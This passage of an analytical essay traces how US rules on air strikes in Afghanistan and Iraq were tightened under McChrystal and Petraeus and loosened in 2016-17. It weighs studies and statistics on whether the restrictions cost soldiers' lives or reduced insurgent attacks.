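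The military did little to support the second account. AFP's *Marines' plea for help under investigation* (2009) reports that on 9 September the Pentagon's press secretary said the helicopters had been slow because of the distance they had to fly, and that he could not confirm whether anyone had refused artillery. The investigators later found that a gunship had been minutes away. The official summary of their findings, Combined Joint Task Force-82's *Ganjgal investigation findings released* (2010), appeared on the same day as Dadkhah's article. It attributes the delay in support to the absence of "appropriate personnel" from the planning and to the severity of the situation. It does not mention the majors, the reprimands or the directive, so nothing in it contradicts the claim that the rules killed five Americans.

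The first account was also more useful to a campaigner, because it blamed a named general for a policy that Congress could press him to change, while the second blamed unnamed officers whom the Army had already reprimanded. Even the Military.com post that published the investigators' harshest findings said that the battle raised "still more questions" about McChrystal's restrictive rules.

Swenson's battalion commander recommended him for the Medal of Honor in December 2009, but the paperwork disappeared, which gave people a reason to suspect a cover-up. Swenson suspected that his criticism of the rules had made him "powerful enemies". StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2011) said that officers had refused to support the trapped men because of a new general's strict rules, and that the Army had ignored Swenson for saying so. In October 2013, the Department of Defense Inspector General found no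 evidence that any senior official had lost or destroyed the file, and pointed instead to a disorganised awards office that, according to several witnesses, often lost recommendations.

### How the rules became stricter on the way down

Soldiers in other units also described rules that were not in the parts of McChrystal's directive that ISAF released. The Pulitzer Center's *Will Petraeus Change the Rules for Shooting Back?* (2010) describes a night ambush on an Army convoy at the edge of Kandahar that June. Shrapnel hit a turret gunner in the arm. The other soldiers could see muzzle flashes, but they thought they had to identify the man firing before they could shoot back, and they waited until an officer radioed permission, by which time the attackers had gone.

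Marines in Marjah, Helmand, said they could not shoot until someone shot at them, even if they could see people preparing to attack. The US standing rules allow a unit to act on hostile intent, before the first shot. A British sergeant or warrant officer in Sangin, whom Felter and Shapiro quote, went further, saying "we have got people shooting us and we are not allowed to shoot back".

The Christian Science Monitor's *Afghanistan war* repeats a complaint that the columnist George Will had published. Taliban fighters were firing mortars at a position at night, and a soldier there asked to find them with an illumination round, a flare that drifts down on a small parachute. An officer refused because the round might cause collateral damage, though it can hurt someone only by landing on them or setting them on fire.

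An ISAF spokesman told the Pulitzer Center's reporter that this was largely a problem of "perception". He had a point, because the later directives added guidance without changing NATO's rules of engagement. But a soldier who holds fire because he misunderstands the rules is in as much danger as if they had actually forbidden him to shoot.

Several things made the rules stricter. A headquarters may tighten the orders it receives but not loosen them, so changes along the chain can only add restrictions. Suppose a brigade requires its own approval for artillery near any village, and a battalion under it defines "near" as within a kilometre. Each addition seems prudent to the officer who makes it, but the platoon has to satisfy both and wait for both headquarters to answer. Swenson complained that the lowest level that could authorise fire sat "at an echelon above reality".

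Officers also risked more by approving a strike than by refusing one. They could expect an inquiry, perhaps one ordered by President Karzai, if a strike they approved killed civilians, whereas they usually faced nothing for refusing a strike unless soldiers died and somebody investigated. One Ranger commander told Felter and Shapiro that his men understood why the directive mattered, but that much of their compliance came from fear of "shutting down the Task Force", their special operations unit. He had been on a few hundred raids and thought that anyone could say anything about a raid afterwards, however well it had gone.

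The Rangers had some reason to think so. During a raid in Ghazni province in 2010, they shot a fighter who was firing at them, and rounds passed through him and hit a woman behind him whom they could not see. The unit's own inquiry supported their account, but an Afghan presidential inquiry concluded that nobody had provoked them and that no Taliban had been in the house. Soldiers who expect their account to be rejected will be much more cautious than the rules require.

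Another Ranger officer described a refusal that seems to have followed from McChrystal's directive as written, rather than from middle management's additions to it. A platoon came under fire from a two-storey compound and had a man seriously wounded. Their grenades, machine guns and shoulder-fired rockets could not get through the thick walls, so they asked an Apache helicopter to fire a Hellfire missile at the building. Headquarters refused and told them to withdraw. The officer said such missions were the hardest to explain to his men. But the directive put withdrawal ahead of bombing a compound, and these troops could withdraw. A commander could fix the flare problem by telling officers to read the order properly, but would have to change the order to allow the missile strike.

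### Petraeus at the Senate

McChrystal lost his command in June 2010 over a Rolling Stone article that quoted his staff disparaging senior US political leaders, not over the directive. But his replacement needed Senate confirmation, which gave the directive's critics a chance to raise their complaints with the one person who could rewrite it. That month was also the deadliest of the war so far for foreign troops.

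President Obama nominated Petraeus, who had overseen the US military's counterinsurgency manual and supported McChrystal's approach from his post at CENTCOM. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Nomination of General David H. Petraeus* (2010), the transcript of the 29 June hearing, shows Petraeus raising the complaints before any senator asked about them. He told "the mothers and fathers of those fighting in Afghanistan" that he saw it as "a moral imperative to bring all assets to bear" to protect their children. He had already discussed this with Karzai, who agreed. He said of the troops' concerns about the rules, "I will look very hard at this issue."

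When Senator Jack Reed asked him to elaborate, he said that the rules of engagement were "fairly standard" and that the directive existed because a bomb on a house can kill a lot of innocent people if nobody is sure who is inside. He wanted to check whether leaders at certain levels were making it "more bureaucratic or more restrictive than necessary". He had therefore told the troops that they had a case, and placed the fault with officers between them and McChrystal. He also promised to keep reducing civilian deaths "to an absolute minimum".

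The press believed that change had been promised. Stars and Stripes reported that the strategy would stay the same but some of the rules might change. PBS NewsHour's *The Struggle Over Rules of Engagement in Afghanistan* (2010) previewed a lead story for 14 July on the fighting and the rise in US deaths, and called the rules "a particular point of debate".

### The directive of August 2010

Petraeus issued his own directive on 1 August. ISAF (2010) released parts of it three days later and described it as a refinement that incorporated much of the old one.

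| | McChrystal, July 2009 | Petraeus, August 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Test before an air strike or indirect fire | Weigh the gain against the cost of civilian casualties; fire on compounds only under very limited conditions | The approving commander must determine that no civilians are present |
| If nobody can tell who is there | No general rule in the released text | No fire, except under two classified conditions concerning risk to ISAF and Afghan forces |
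| Self-defence | Allowed where no other options would counter the threat | The same, and commanders must "reinforce the right and obligation" to defend themselves and their Afghan partners |
| Risk to troops | Restraint "entails risks to our troops", and alienating the population would bring greater ones | Protecting civilians and protecting troops are both moral imperatives |
| Extra restrictions by subordinates | No ban in the released text | Forbidden without Petraeus's approval |

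Petraeus also closed a loophole by barring commanders from assuming that a building was empty because aircraft had already hit it or because it looked uninhabitable. He wanted Afghan forces to partner in every operation and patrol because he thought they would notice things foreigners missed. In the same directive, he told the troops to "take the fight to the enemy" and to "redouble" their efforts to spare civilians.

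The Christian Science Monitor described the new order as relaxing the rules "around the edges". Felter and Shapiro write that Petraeus worried that his predecessor's restrictions had gone too far, and that he tried to shift the balance of risk between Afghan civilians and US troops. The tone certainly changed. McChrystal had asked soldiers to accept danger for the sake of the campaign, whereas Petraeus gave their safety the same weight as that of civilians.

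McChrystal had reserved his strictest conditions for residential compounds, but Petraeus's test applied to air strikes and indirect fire anywhere, including a riverbed like the one in Kunduz. Under that test, the German officers there would have had to determine that no civilians were in the crowd around the tankers, unless one of the two exceptions applied. If no threatened unit needed the strike, the casualty cut-off value was irrelevant, because one known civilian was enough to rule the strike out.

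The ban on extra restrictions, by contrast, loosened the rules for some units. An officer who wanted to forbid flares near houses, or make troops wait for permission to return fire, now needed a four-star general's approval. Units that had been under such rules could now use force that their immediate commanders had forbidden, most of which McChrystal had never forbidden. The new order as a whole is therefore best described as a correction, although it tightened the written test.

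ISAF summarised the two secret exceptions as covering situations where the safety of its own or Afghan forces was "at risk". Read broadly, that would have allowed the Rangers to use a Hellfire, because men taking fire from a building are at risk. On that reading, Petraeus's order did loosen the rule on compounds. But he also kept McChrystal's note about self-defence, which required that no other options be available, and the Rangers did have another option. Outsiders cannot tell whether ISAF's officers read the exceptions that broadly.

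The new order also did not remove the reason officers had been overcautious. Petraeus could forbid a colonel to add a rule, but he could not easily stop a nervous major from deciding that he could not rule out civilians. If anything, the new test gave the major a better excuse. Ultimately, Petraeus relied on telling the troops that they had his "full support", and on commanders believing him. At Ganjgal, his order might have made the officers at Base Joyce quicker to approve artillery near a village, but the two majors would still have been absent from the operations centre.

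## Whether the restrictions cost soldiers' lives

American deaths in Afghanistan rose steeply in 2009 and 2010, while ISAF was restricting air strikes and artillery, and critics of McChrystal's directive blamed the restrictions. The Washington Times (2013) made their case with annual death totals. In 2010, the first full year of President Obama's troop surge, 499 Americans died. That was about three times the total for 2008 and five times the annual total in 2006 and 2007, but the number of US troops had only about doubled, from 40,000 to 85,000. If those figures are right, the danger to the average soldier rose, so the larger force cannot fully explain the increase in deaths.

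The rules could have endangered soldiers in two ways. A unit caught in an ambush may need aircraft or artillery to get out, and the directive made both harder to obtain. A Taliban fighter who survives because the rules forbid bombing the house he is in can plant a bomb the following week. Thomas McInerney, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, told the newspaper that "we handcuffed our troops in combat needlessly". The newspaper was more careful, and conceded that a connection between the deaths and the rules was "difficult to confirm".

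The critics' claim is plausible. Troops used close air support in a much smaller share of major clashes after the directive, and some soldiers very likely died as a result. It is harder to know how many did, or whether restraint saved others by giving Afghans fewer reasons to fight.

### Deaths and troop numbers

James Russell, who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School and had done research in Afghanistan, gave the Washington Times a different explanation for the deaths. The surge had sent troops into Helmand province to fight the Taliban on ground the Taliban controlled. He thought the rules had complicated operations, but he knew of no way to show that they had raised the death toll.

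The table uses the newspaper's figures. It sets 2008 deaths at a third of the 2010 total and assumes that the 40,000 troops were there in 2008.

| Year | US troops | US deaths | Deaths per 1,000 troops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 40,000 | about 166 | 4.2 |
| 2010 | 85,000 | 499 | 5.9 |
| 2011 | 100,000 | 419 | 4.2 |

Both explanations predict the rise in the death rate between 2008 and 2010, because the directive and the surge arrived at about the same time and affected the same troops. The critics can also explain why the rate returned to its 2008 level in 2011, even though Petraeus had kept the restrictions and tightened the written test for a strike. He had also forbidden officers to add restrictions of their own, and World Politics Review describes a "dramatic expansion" in air strikes after he took command, so critics can say that soldiers were safer because they had their air support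 back. Russell can instead attribute the fall to soldiers having already taken the most dangerous ground.

Even the rise in the death rate depends on which troop count is used. Kolenda, Reid and colleagues (2016), in *The Strategic Costs of Civilian Harm*, say that US troop levels roughly tripled between 2008 and 2010. If so, deaths rose in about the same proportion as troops, and there is no added risk per soldier to explain. The two sources probably counted at different times of year, which makes a large difference when thousands of soldiers are arriving every month.

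Neither source breaks down deaths by province, though such a breakdown would be more useful. If the rules were to blame, soldiers should have been in more danger in the eastern valleys where US forces had fought for years, as well as in Helmand and Kandahar.

### How the troops died

Kolenda and his co-authors looked instead at what killed the soldiers. In a report for the Open Society Foundations, they concluded with "high confidence" that ISAF's efforts to protect civilians did not endanger its troops. Kolenda had a stake in the answer because he had commanded troops in Afghanistan, drafted McChrystal's assessment of the war and helped design the reforms.

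Improvised bombs and suicide attacks killed 265 Americans in 2010, 60% of all deaths from hostile action and nearly as many as in the previous three years combined. An air strike cannot help a soldier who has already stepped on a bomb, so the paper treats the bombs as a separate cause of death from the rules. This is mostly reasonable, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the rules let fighters escape and plant bombs later.

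The better evidence concerns ground engagements, in which troops are most likely to call for aircraft or artillery to save themselves. Kolenda and colleagues divide US deaths in these engagements by the number of US troops in the country. They report that this rate fell by 7% between 2006, the year before ISAF's first tactical directive, and 2012, the last full year in which ISAF led the fighting, and that it fell by 22% between 2010 and 2012. In War on the Rocks, Kolenda writes that it fell by 26% between 2010 and 2011.

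Those comparisons make the rules look harmless, but the report also says that the rate rose by 19% between 2006 and its peak in 2010. Taking the 2006 rate as 100, the rate was 119 in 2010, about 88 in 2011 and 93 in 2012. An advocate of restraint can therefore cite a fall of 7% (2006 to 2012), 22% (2010 to 2012) or 26% (2010 to 2011), while a critic can cite the rise to 2010. None of these figures compares the months before and after July 2009, when McChrystal issued his directive, though that is the natural comparison.

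The paper also bases its death rates on the number of troops at the end of each year. During the build-up, that number was higher than the year's average, so the death rate looked too low. The opposite happened during the withdrawal. The real peak in 2010 was therefore probably higher than reported, and the fall by 2012 probably larger.

A death rate per soldier also doesn't account for how much fighting each soldier did. Like Russell, the authors attribute the peak to newly arrived troops fighting their way into Taliban strongholds in Helmand, Kandahar and Wardak. But if the amount of fighting can explain why the rate rose under the restrictions, it can also explain why the rate later fell. Deaths per firefight would be a much better measure.

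Another of their statistics is even weaker. The share of American deaths in direct-fire engagements fell between 2006–07 and 2011, but bombs were killing so many more people that the share would have fallen even if firefights had become somewhat deadlier.

The figures are more persuasive on whether the rules "handcuffed" the force. Night raids increased fivefold between February 2009 and December 2010. Aircraft released weapons on 2,517 sorties in 2010, up from 2,050 in 2009, while civilian deaths from air strikes fell from 359 to 171. A force can evidently bomb more often and kill fewer civilians if it chooses its strikes better. But both the force and the war were growing in this period, and a higher total does not help a platoon whose own request for a strike was refused.

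### Whether killing civilians led to more attacks

McChrystal had argued that soldiers would be safer in the long run if they killed fewer civilians. The best attempt to test this claim is *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010), which examined whether insurgents attacked more often in a district after ISAF had killed or wounded civilians there.

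They used ISAF records from January 2009 to March 2010, which list 4,077 civilian casualties and 24,937 combat incidents. The incidents include firefights, shelling, roadside bombs, and bombs that troops found before they exploded. The researchers grouped the data by district and two-week period, and adjusted for population.

ISAF killed more civilians where it fought more, and insurgents also attacked more there, so civilian deaths and insurgent attacks would rise together even if neither caused the other. The study dealt with this by using the element of chance in civilian casualties. Even when the amount of fighting is predictable, whether a mortar shell hits an empty yard or a family depends heavily on chance. Consistent with this, a district's usual level of violence, the month and the recent trend in attacks together explained 63% of the variation in combat incidents, but only about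 3% of the variation in civilian casualties caused by ISAF.

They then grouped districts with a similar ethnic make-up and history of attacks in the same quarter of the year. Within each group, they compared periods when ISAF had harmed more civilians with periods when it had harmed fewer, and counted the attacks that followed.

A typical incident caused by ISAF killed or wounded two civilians and led to about one more violent incident over the next six weeks in an average district of 83,000 people. The effect peaked 14 weeks later, and violence stayed higher for about six months. Casualties caused by insurgents had no clear effect.

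This pattern also helps explain why attacks increased. The rise was slow, local and almost entirely in Pashtun areas, which is consistent with relatives and neighbours of the victims joining the insurgency to avenge them. If the cause had been villagers withholding information from ISAF, attacks should have risen within a couple of weeks. If it had been general anger among Afghans at the news, attacks should have risen in neighbouring districts too.

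The result is credible but not overwhelming. The researchers tested whether civilian casualties that ISAF caused later "predicted" earlier attacks, which would have suggested that something else was driving both, and found that they did not. But in a simpler analysis without matching, the increase appeared in roadside bombs and not in combat incidents overall. The researchers consider bombs the cleaner measure because insurgents almost always start those attacks, whereas a firefight may begin with an ISAF raid. Bombs also killed most of the Americans who died in Afghanistan in 2010, so the narrower result is still important.

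ISAF's records are another weakness. In them, air strikes account for only about 6% of the casualties ISAF caused among women and children, less than road accidents. In the UN mission's figures for 2009, air strikes account for about 60% of the civilian deaths caused by pro-government forces. The two counts cover different things, but the gap is large enough to suggest that ISAF's records missed many victims of bombing.

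The estimate also shrank. In the July 2010 version of the paper, Condra and colleagues estimated the effect at six additional incidents, and Time repeated that number in *McChrystal's Rules Helped Reduce Attacks, Study Says* while Petraeus was reviewing the directive. The October revision lowered it to one, though its introduction still prints the old figure. Time's headline also claimed more than the research showed. Condra and colleagues studied the effect of civilian casualties and did not compare attacks under strict and loose rules. Concluding that the rules reduced attacks requires assuming that they reduced civilian casualties (which they probably did) and that they didn't encourage attacks in some other way.

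An earlier study inside ISAF reached a similar conclusion. In April 2010, according to Felter and Shapiro, members of the counterinsurgency advisory team told McChrystal that civilian deaths caused by ISAF led to more attacks on coalition forces for 14 weeks. McChrystal later recalled that this "really affected" him. The study should not count as independent confirmation, because Felter led the team and co-wrote the later paper. Unlike that paper, the internal study found that civilian casualties caused by the Taliban also led to more attacks on ISAF, though the effect was much smaller.

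### Why Iraq was different

Condra and colleagues repeated their analysis for Iraq, covering 2004 to 2008. Their casualty records came from Iraq Body Count, a non-profit that relies mainly on press reports. They found no lasting increase in attacks after Coalition forces killed civilians and, if anything, a decrease.

In *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), Condra and Shapiro found a shorter-term effect by examining Iraq's 104 districts week by week. More insurgent attacks followed when the Coalition killed civilians, and fewer followed when insurgents killed them, except in Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular. They attribute this to angry civilians telling the other side where fighters and weapons are, which leads to raids. Felter and Shapiro report that in 2007 and early 2008, a typical incident in which the Coalition killed civilians reduced the telephone tips it received in that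 province by about 1.6 over the following week.

The difference may come from what limited each insurgency. In Iraq's cities, where there were many foreign troops and potential witnesses, insurgents depended on people keeping quiet. In rural Afghanistan, with far fewer troops per head of population, insurgents were harder to find and seem to have been limited mainly by the number of men willing to fight. This explanation is sensible, but it was proposed after the results were known, and two wars are not enough to test it. Whether or not it is right, a commander could not assume the benefit would be the same size in the next war.

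### How large the costs and benefits might be

The published figures allow a very rough estimate. About 175 of the Americans killed by hostile action in 2010 died from something other than improvised bombs or suicide attacks. If all of them died in ground engagements, and the rules caused the whole 19% rise in the death rate since 2006, the rules would have caused about 28 American deaths that year. The number would be much lower if the fighting in Helmand and Kandahar explains most of the rise, and higher if the death rate would otherwise have fallen or if many of the fighters ISAF spared went on to plant bombs.

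On the other side, insurgents caused more than 86% of the civilian casualties in ISAF's records, so ISAF caused at most about 570, in perhaps 285 incidents. If each incident led to one additional attack, those attacks would make up about 1% of all the violence in the period, or 5% if the effect continued at the same rate for six months. The number of civilians ISAF killed or wounded per combat incident fell by roughly half in 2009. If the directive caused this drop, it prevented about as many casualties as still occurred, and so about as many attacks as those remaining casualties provoked. If the prevented attacks had been as deadly as the average, they would have killed roughly 5 to 20 Americans in a year like 2010.

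Neither estimate is reliable enough to show whether the rules caused more soldiers' deaths than they prevented, but together they suggest that both sides exaggerated. Unless the fighters who escaped did a great deal of damage, the rules were a minor cause of the rise in American deaths. The measured reduction in revenge attacks was also too small for restraint to have saved hundreds of soldiers a year. McChrystal's larger claim was that ISAF would lose the war if it lost the population's support. A comparison between districts cannot test this because it would miss any effect that civilian deaths had on the whole country at once, such as damage to relations with President Karzai.

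Felter and Shapiro concede to critics that the restrictions protected the Taliban and sometimes disappointed Afghan soldiers who relied on American firepower. They also think the right amount of restraint varies by situation, even within the same war.

Later work has not settled whether the restrictions led to more deaths among soldiers. Kolenda and colleagues and Felter and Shapiro both examined the question several years after the directive, but neither compared firefights in which headquarters refused air support with similar ones in which it agreed, which would be the most direct test. That comparison would be difficult because headquarters presumably approved the most desperate requests more readily, so the units that got help might have lost more men than those that did not.

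### Why the costs were easier to see

When a soldier dies after a headquarters refuses an air strike, his friends know about the refusal because they heard it over the radio, and a reporter can ask who gave the order. The five Americans who died after the ambush at Ganjgal became the main evidence against the directive, even though Army investigators blamed negligent officers. But if the restrictions kept ISAF from killing a man in Helmand, and his brother therefore never joined the Taliban, nobody can identify the soldiers who survived as a result.

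The delay makes this worse, because the effect that Condra and colleagues measured peaked after more than three months. By then the unit that held its fire might have moved on, and the soldiers who benefited might have belonged to its replacement. No single patrol could notice one fewer attack in a district of 83,000 people over six weeks. Felter and Shapiro make a similar point, that soldiers in combat can easily see the risk of holding fire but not the strategic benefit. Some of the benefit may never appear in casualty figures. Kolenda and colleagues cite psychologists who think soldiers are at higher risk of post-traumatic stress and suicide if they take part in killing civilians, even by accident.

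Congress would have heard about deaths the directive caused but not about deaths it prevented, whether it caused 28 a year and prevented 5 or caused 5 and prevented 28. This would skew the argument even if the critics were right. The anger of bereaved families is therefore good evidence that a restrictive rule does some harm, but almost no evidence about whether the harm exceeds the benefits.

The same reasoning makes loosening the rules attractive. A commander who relaxes a rule can expect thanks from the next platoon that gets the air strike it requested. If that strike kills a villager and the villager's brother plants a bomb three months later, nobody is likely to trace the bomb to the relaxed rule.

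Some of the harm from restraint was also hard to see. A fighter who escaped an air strike and killed someone elsewhere is as hard to trace as a man who never took up arms. Karzai and the Afghan press could point to the dead at Azizabad, but not to the Americans whom air strikes had saved. Pressure from Afghans to tighten the rules was therefore no better a guide to the total harm than pressure from Americans to loosen them, though the members of Congress who questioned ISAF's commanders answered to American voters.

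## How strike rules were loosened in Iraq and Afghanistan in 2016 and 2017

In 2016 and 2017 the United States loosened its rules on air strikes in Iraq and Afghanistan, though it repealed very little. It let lower ranks approve strikes, raised the number of expected civilian deaths at which a more senior commander had to decide, and removed a condition on how close the enemy had to be. Officials usually presented these changes as administrative adjustments.

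The first two changes came in the war against Islamic State (ISIS), which captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, in June 2014. A US-led coalition began bombing ISIS that August, while Iraqi, Kurdish and Syrian forces fought on the ground. At first, CENTCOM set the casualty cut-off value at zero, so a strike that risked killing even one civilian needed a senior leader's approval. RAND, a research institute that interviewed many of the commanders, attributes this strict limit partly to the fact that the Iraqi government had invited the coalition and could have withdrawn the invitation at any time.

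In the first ten months of the campaign against ISIS, 74% of the coalition's air-to-ground missions returned without dropping a weapon. David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, complained to The Washington Times (2016) about "immaculate warfare". The Mitchell Institute (2021), which studies and promotes air power, later argued that strict rules and a reluctance to bomb ISIS heavily in Syria had prolonged the war by two years or more. RAND agrees that the rules held air power back, but also found that the aircraft had few targets. Iraqi forces were not yet advancing, ISIS had stopped moving in the open, and commanders had too few drones to find it. Looser rules alone would probably not have won the war two years sooner.

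### Moving approval downward

Most strikes went through a strike cell, a command post far from the front. Its staff watched drone video, checked that the target was ISIS and that the strike complied with the rules, chose a weapon and cleared the airspace. A US general and an Iraqi or Kurdish official then both had to approve the strike. US officers advising Iraqi units could pass on a request but not approve it.

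Approval had moved down the ranks before the battle for Mosul began. The table separates ordinary strikes from those that might kill civilians.

| | Who could approve an ordinary strike | Who could approve a strike that might kill civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the war | At one point, only the three-star general commanding the coalition task force | The head of CENTCOM |
| By spring 2016 | One-star generals running strike cells | The task force commander or his deputy |
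| After 26 December 2016 | Also some US advisers with Iraqi units | No further change announced |

Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) dates the change in the right-hand column to the autumn of 2015, soon after Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland took over the task force. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement*, a coalition spokesman calls the change "incremental", and a Pentagon spokesman says it made the force "faster and more agile" without changing its standards.

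The Iraqi attack on Mosul began in mid-October 2016. The Counter-Terrorism Service, an elite US-trained force, led the fighting in the east of the city. It cleared the streets house by house, with little air support and with orders to spare civilians. ISIS sent out ten to fifteen car bombs a day, and RAND reports that about 80% of them killed or damaged Iraqi units. Krick, Petkun and Revkin (2025), in *Civilian Harm and Military Legitimacy*, say the battle depleted the Service by 75%, citing Amnesty International. They also quote an Iraqi commander saying that his men could not simply bomb a neighbourhood before clearing it, and "that is costing us men". By December the advance had nearly stopped.

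On 26 December Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, MacFarland's successor, issued Tactical Directive 1, which sent more advisers to the front and allowed some of them to order air strikes and artillery without going through a strike cell. CFJC Today's *US changes rules of engagement for Mosul fight in Iraq* (2017), an Associated Press report, describes how this worked two months later. An Iraqi general whose troops were under mortar fire telephoned his American adviser, Lieutenant Colonel James Browning, in a nearby village. Browning then called a coalition base and asked it to find the mortar and destroy it. Before the directive, he said, the request "would have gone through a whole bureaucracy and through Baghdad". A second directive, issued early in 2017, extended the authority to lieutenant colonels like Browning, when it had previously required a brigadier general, two ranks higher.

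Townsend made this change because Iraq was running out of its best troops and the offensive might fail. Unlike McChrystal and Petraeus, he was not under pressure from American parents writing to their senators, since the soldiers dying under the strict rules were Iraqis.

The directive bypassed the strike cells less often than headlines suggested. Most strikes still went through the cells, which were better able to manage the crowded airspace (more than 40 coalition aircraft flew over the city at once in late November). According to RAND, advisers used their new authority mainly to fire artillery back at ISIS, and only sometimes for air strikes. Krick and colleagues write that the directive gave this authority to lower-level Iraqi commanders, but that seems to be a mistake, since RAND and Browning both say US advisers held it. Still, an adviser who knows the battle mostly from an Iraqi general's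 phone calls depends heavily on that general's judgement.

Officials disagreed about whether the rules had changed. In February 2017, the coalition's spokesman confirmed that Townsend's directive adjusted the rules of engagement. On 27 March, after reports that a strike in west Mosul had killed well over a hundred civilians, a CENTCOM spokesman told The Washington Times (2017) that the rules had not changed. Townsend acknowledged "minor adjustments" that week but told reporters that the details were classified, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017). Then General Joseph Votel, the head of CENTCOM, told a House committee, "We have not relaxed the rules of engagement." Axios' *CENTCOM* (2017) reported his denial alongside the two directives. At the same hearing, Votel said that commanders could now delegate control of air power "down to the tactical edge", The Washington Times (2017) reported.

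Votel was right if "relaxed" means permitting targets that the rules used to forbid. But who approves a strike affects which strikes happen. A general in a command post, with lawyers and several video feeds, will refuse some requests that a lieutenant colonel would grant to a partner under fire. The directive also cut steps from the vetting process, and Human Rights Watch expressed concern about this in *Iraq* (2017).

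### Raising the casualty cut-off value

Strikes above the casualty cut-off value could still go ahead if a more senior person approved them. That person might be the head of the air operations centre, the defence secretary or even the president, according to Defense Daily. Raising the value therefore also moves approval to lower ranks, but only for the strikes most likely to kill civilians.

Military Times gives the example of an ISIS machine-gunner firing from a rooftop in Ramadi, with families possibly living on the floors below. Under a non-combatant casualty value of zero, the local commander had to refer the decision to a superior, and the gunner might leave before an answer came. A value of 10 let the local commander decide, which also left the legal judgement about proportionality to a more junior officer.

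RAND says the coalition raised the value "slightly" towards the end of the period from August 2014 to March 2016, though the goal remained zero. The change sounds larger in Military Times, where six defence officials said the value reached 10 or more in some areas. These areas could be as small as a city block, and the permission could last only a few hours. The two accounts are consistent if commanders used the higher values as exceptions. The riskiest strikes still needed White House approval.

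Krick and colleagues, citing RAND, place this rise in late 2016, at about the same time as Tactical Directive 1. But the RAND passage covers a period that ended in March 2016, at least six months before the attack on Mosul. The coalition seems instead to have raised the number because Ash Carter, then defence secretary, wanted to speed up the war, and MacFarland wanted to attack the oil facilities and banks that paid ISIS fighters. Civilians worked in the oilfields and visited the banks. When the coalition bombed a cash store in Mosul in January 2016, it was prepared to kill a single-digit number of civilians to burn tens of millions of dollars.

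A value of 10 was not high compared with earlier wars. A retired officer told Military Times that the value for some targets had been 26 during the troop surge in Iraq that began in 2007, and nine in Afghanistan in 2010. If the officer remembered correctly, starting at zero was unusual. However, the Afghan figure is hard to reconcile with Petraeus's order that commanders determine that no civilians were present, unless it applied to his classified exceptions.

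The Washington Times (2017) reported that in January 2017 advisers close to Jim Mattis, President Trump's first defence secretary, considered raising the number again. At the end of March the newspaper still described this as a proposal. In 2018 the Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine, and few people outside the military noticed. The removal made loosening harder to see, because a change in the value, such as the rise from zero to 10, had shown anyone who knew of it that the rule had changed. It did not in itself permit more deaths.

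A government can also change the rank needed to approve a strike and the number of expected civilian deaths allowed at the same time. Israel reportedly did this in October 2023 by letting mid-ranking officers approve strikes expected to kill up to 20 civilians.

### Dropping the proximity requirement

NATO's combat mission in Afghanistan ended in 2014, and most of the remaining US troops trained and advised Afghan forces. US aircraft could attack Taliban fighters who were shooting at or otherwise threatening American or Afghan forces. A requirement that targets be near friendly forces limited many strikes to this sort of contact, so Taliban fighters resting in a valley far from any friendly unit were often safe from air attack.

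On 3 October 2017, Defense Secretary Jim Mattis told two congressional committees that he had dropped the proximity requirement for strikes in Afghanistan. "We are no longer bound by the need for proximity to our forces," he told the House Armed Services Committee, according to Defense News. General John Nicholson, the US commander in Afghanistan, could now decide to attack the Taliban in an assembly area or a training camp.

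Removing this condition changed the basis on which the United States chose its targets. Taliban fighters had usually become targets because of what they were doing, but now they could be targeted for belonging to the group. The law of war, as the United States interprets it, already allowed attacks on members of an enemy armed group wherever they were, so Mattis was removing a restriction that his own government had added. His examples were the easiest cases to defend, since a training camp probably contains few civilians. But he told the committee that US forces could go after the Taliban "wherever we find them", and Taliban fighters often slept in villages.

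At the same hearings, Mattis also announced that American advisers, who had worked mainly at the Afghan army's higher headquarters, would now join its brigades and battalions. Only an American adviser could call in US air support, so most Afghan units in combat had been unable to get it. General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the change would bring air power to the units "most relevant in the fight".

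Some restrictions stayed. Mattis said the United States would still do everything "humanly possible" to avoid killing civilians. In Task & Purpose's *What Mattis' New Rules Of Engagement Mean For The War In Afghanistan*, a Pentagon spokesman said that US forces would not trade civilians' safety for military advantage and would always be allowed to defend themselves. He would not say how the rules defined self-defence for troops in the field, in case the details helped the enemy.

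The new rule was also not yet in force when Mattis described it. Three days after the hearings, The New York Times' *Mattis Discloses Part of Afghanistan Battle Plan* (2017) reported that nobody had issued the change as an order and that officials were still working out the details. Some officers were surprised that he had warned the Taliban in advance. US aircraft had already dropped more weapons in Afghanistan in August 2017 than in any month since August 2012, so the end of the proximity requirement cannot have started the increase in bombing. Some of those bombs probably fell on the Afghan branch of ISIS, which US forces could already strike under looser rules, and commanders may have been making freer use of the authority they already had.

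### Changing who decides outside war zones

President Obama issued a separate policy in May 2013 for attacks on terrorism suspects outside "areas of active hostilities", in countries such as Yemen and Somalia. His Presidential Policy Guidance required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be killed or injured. The target also had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans. Senior officials from several departments reviewed the names that the military and the CIA proposed. The president made the decision when these officials disagreed or when the target was a US citizen. Military and intelligence officials complained that the process was slow.

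President Trump replaced the policy in October 2017. Under his version, the president approved a plan for a whole country, and commanders could then choose targets within it without White House review of each one. He also dropped the requirement that a target pose an imminent threat to Americans, so low-ranking members of a group could be targeted.

The general rule still required near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, but plans for individual countries could vary it. The Biden administration later found that some plans had kept that standard for women and children but required only "reasonable certainty" that a strike would not harm civilian men.

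In early 2017, while the 2013 policy was still in force, Trump also exempted parts of Yemen and Somalia from it by declaring them areas of active hostilities. Obama had done the same for the Libyan city of Sirte in 2016.

### Battlefield pressure and the change of president

The rules for Iraq were loosened before Trump took office, so orders from him do not explain the change. The coalition delegated approval and raised the cut-off value under Obama. Townsend signed Tactical Directive 1 seven weeks after Trump's election but more than three weeks before his inauguration, and The Washington Times (2017) reported that CENTCOM had approved the change. Townsend later told Time that probably the most significant change in his tactical approach came in late November or early December 2016, as the Iraqi advance was stalling. He might have expected Trump, who had campaigned on fighting terrorists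 harder, to approve, but the state of the battle is enough to explain the decision.

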